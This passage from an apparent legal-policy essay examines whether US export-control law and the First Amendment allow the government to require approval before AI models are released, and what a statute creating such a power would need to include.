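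Export law fits model weights fairly well, because the weights are the technology itself and sending them abroad looks like an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export under the "deemed exports" rule. But a customer who sends Fable 5 a question never receives the weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is hard to treat the answer as a release of the model. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it.

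The government could argue that selling access to a model gives away some of its technology, citing the large distillation campaigns. But for ordinary software, the deemed export rules cover only source code, even though a programmer can sometimes reconstruct it from the version that a computer runs. If the possibility of such laborious copying does not bring ordinary software under the rules, it is difficult to see why it should bring access to a chatbot under them.

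Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them, which the company and the government disagreed about. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible but uncertain. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

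The letter was also weak because it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but barred nearly all foreigners. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, and whether prompting a model is an export remains unsettled.

Even if the government won that argument, export control would be the wrong tool for staged authorization because it is meant to restrict only foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. A company with better identity checks could have kept selling to them. The law is also not meant to prevent crimes by Americans or harm that a model causes on its own.

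The June order invokes no particular statute, and Just Security's commentary argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without one. That may partly explain why the administration insists that it grants no permission, since a developer has no decision to challenge if officials never formally approve or refuse a release.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to require permission before someone speaks or publishes. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the amendment protects model weights, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

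Those protections could clash with approval regulation. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and to seek a court's decision quickly. Under approval regulation, the developer bears the burden, and the product stays off the market until the regulator approves it. If courts treated a model like a film, a regulator could not simply wait for the developer to prove the model safe.

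Later decisions were more lenient towards permits that do not depend on what someone wants to say. A regulator could argue that it is judging whether a model can break into computers, not which opinions the model expresses. This argument is good for tests of a hosted model's hacking ability. It is weaker for information about chemistry or biology, where the text itself is dangerous, and for published weights, which resemble a publication more than an online service does. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only limited room to regulate open-weight models.

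Officials might also use approval to influence a model's opinions. The administration has already issued an order against what it calls "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could make secret demands about content a condition of release. A statute could forbid officials to consider a model's political views and require them to record every change they request. Altman's unspecified "many changes" were probably about security, but without such a record the public has to take the company's and the government's word for it.

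### What a statute would have to supply

Congress would first have to create the power to require approval, covering domestic as well as foreign users, and decide which models need it. A definition based only on hacking would miss biological risks, and one based on "state-of-the-art" performance would stop covering a dangerous model as soon as a better one appeared. The statute should name the abilities that require review and let an agency update the tests. Ordinary rulemaking, with public notice and comment on each change, is too slow for benchmarks that can become too easy for new models within months. Congress could exempt the technical tests from this process while keeping the standard for approval in the statute.

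The statute would also need intermediate measures. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies when it finds a problem, and relies instead on emergency export controls and closed-door pressure. Written triggers like those suggested for jailbreaks would need to be backed by a legal power to restrict a single capability or return a model to its previous stage.

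A developer would need to know when it gains a legal right that officials cannot remove without a hearing. One sensible point is when each stage is approved. Before approval, the developer would be an applicant entitled to a timely decision and written reasons. After approval, officials could still narrow access immediately in an emergency, but within days they would have to defend the restriction before a judge, who can examine classified evidence in private.

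The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also have the power to override a restriction. A vote on a single model would probably come too late, since developers replace their models within months, and it would invite lobbying by the company and its competitors. Congress would do better to set an expiry date for the emergency power, so that an administration would have to justify renewing it.

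Finally, one agency would need to be responsible for the decision and have the money to make it. Under the June order, the NSA labels the models, CAISI tested GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked for the limits and the Commerce Secretary discussed them with Altman. If the next release goes badly, each can reasonably say that someone else was responsible for the decision.
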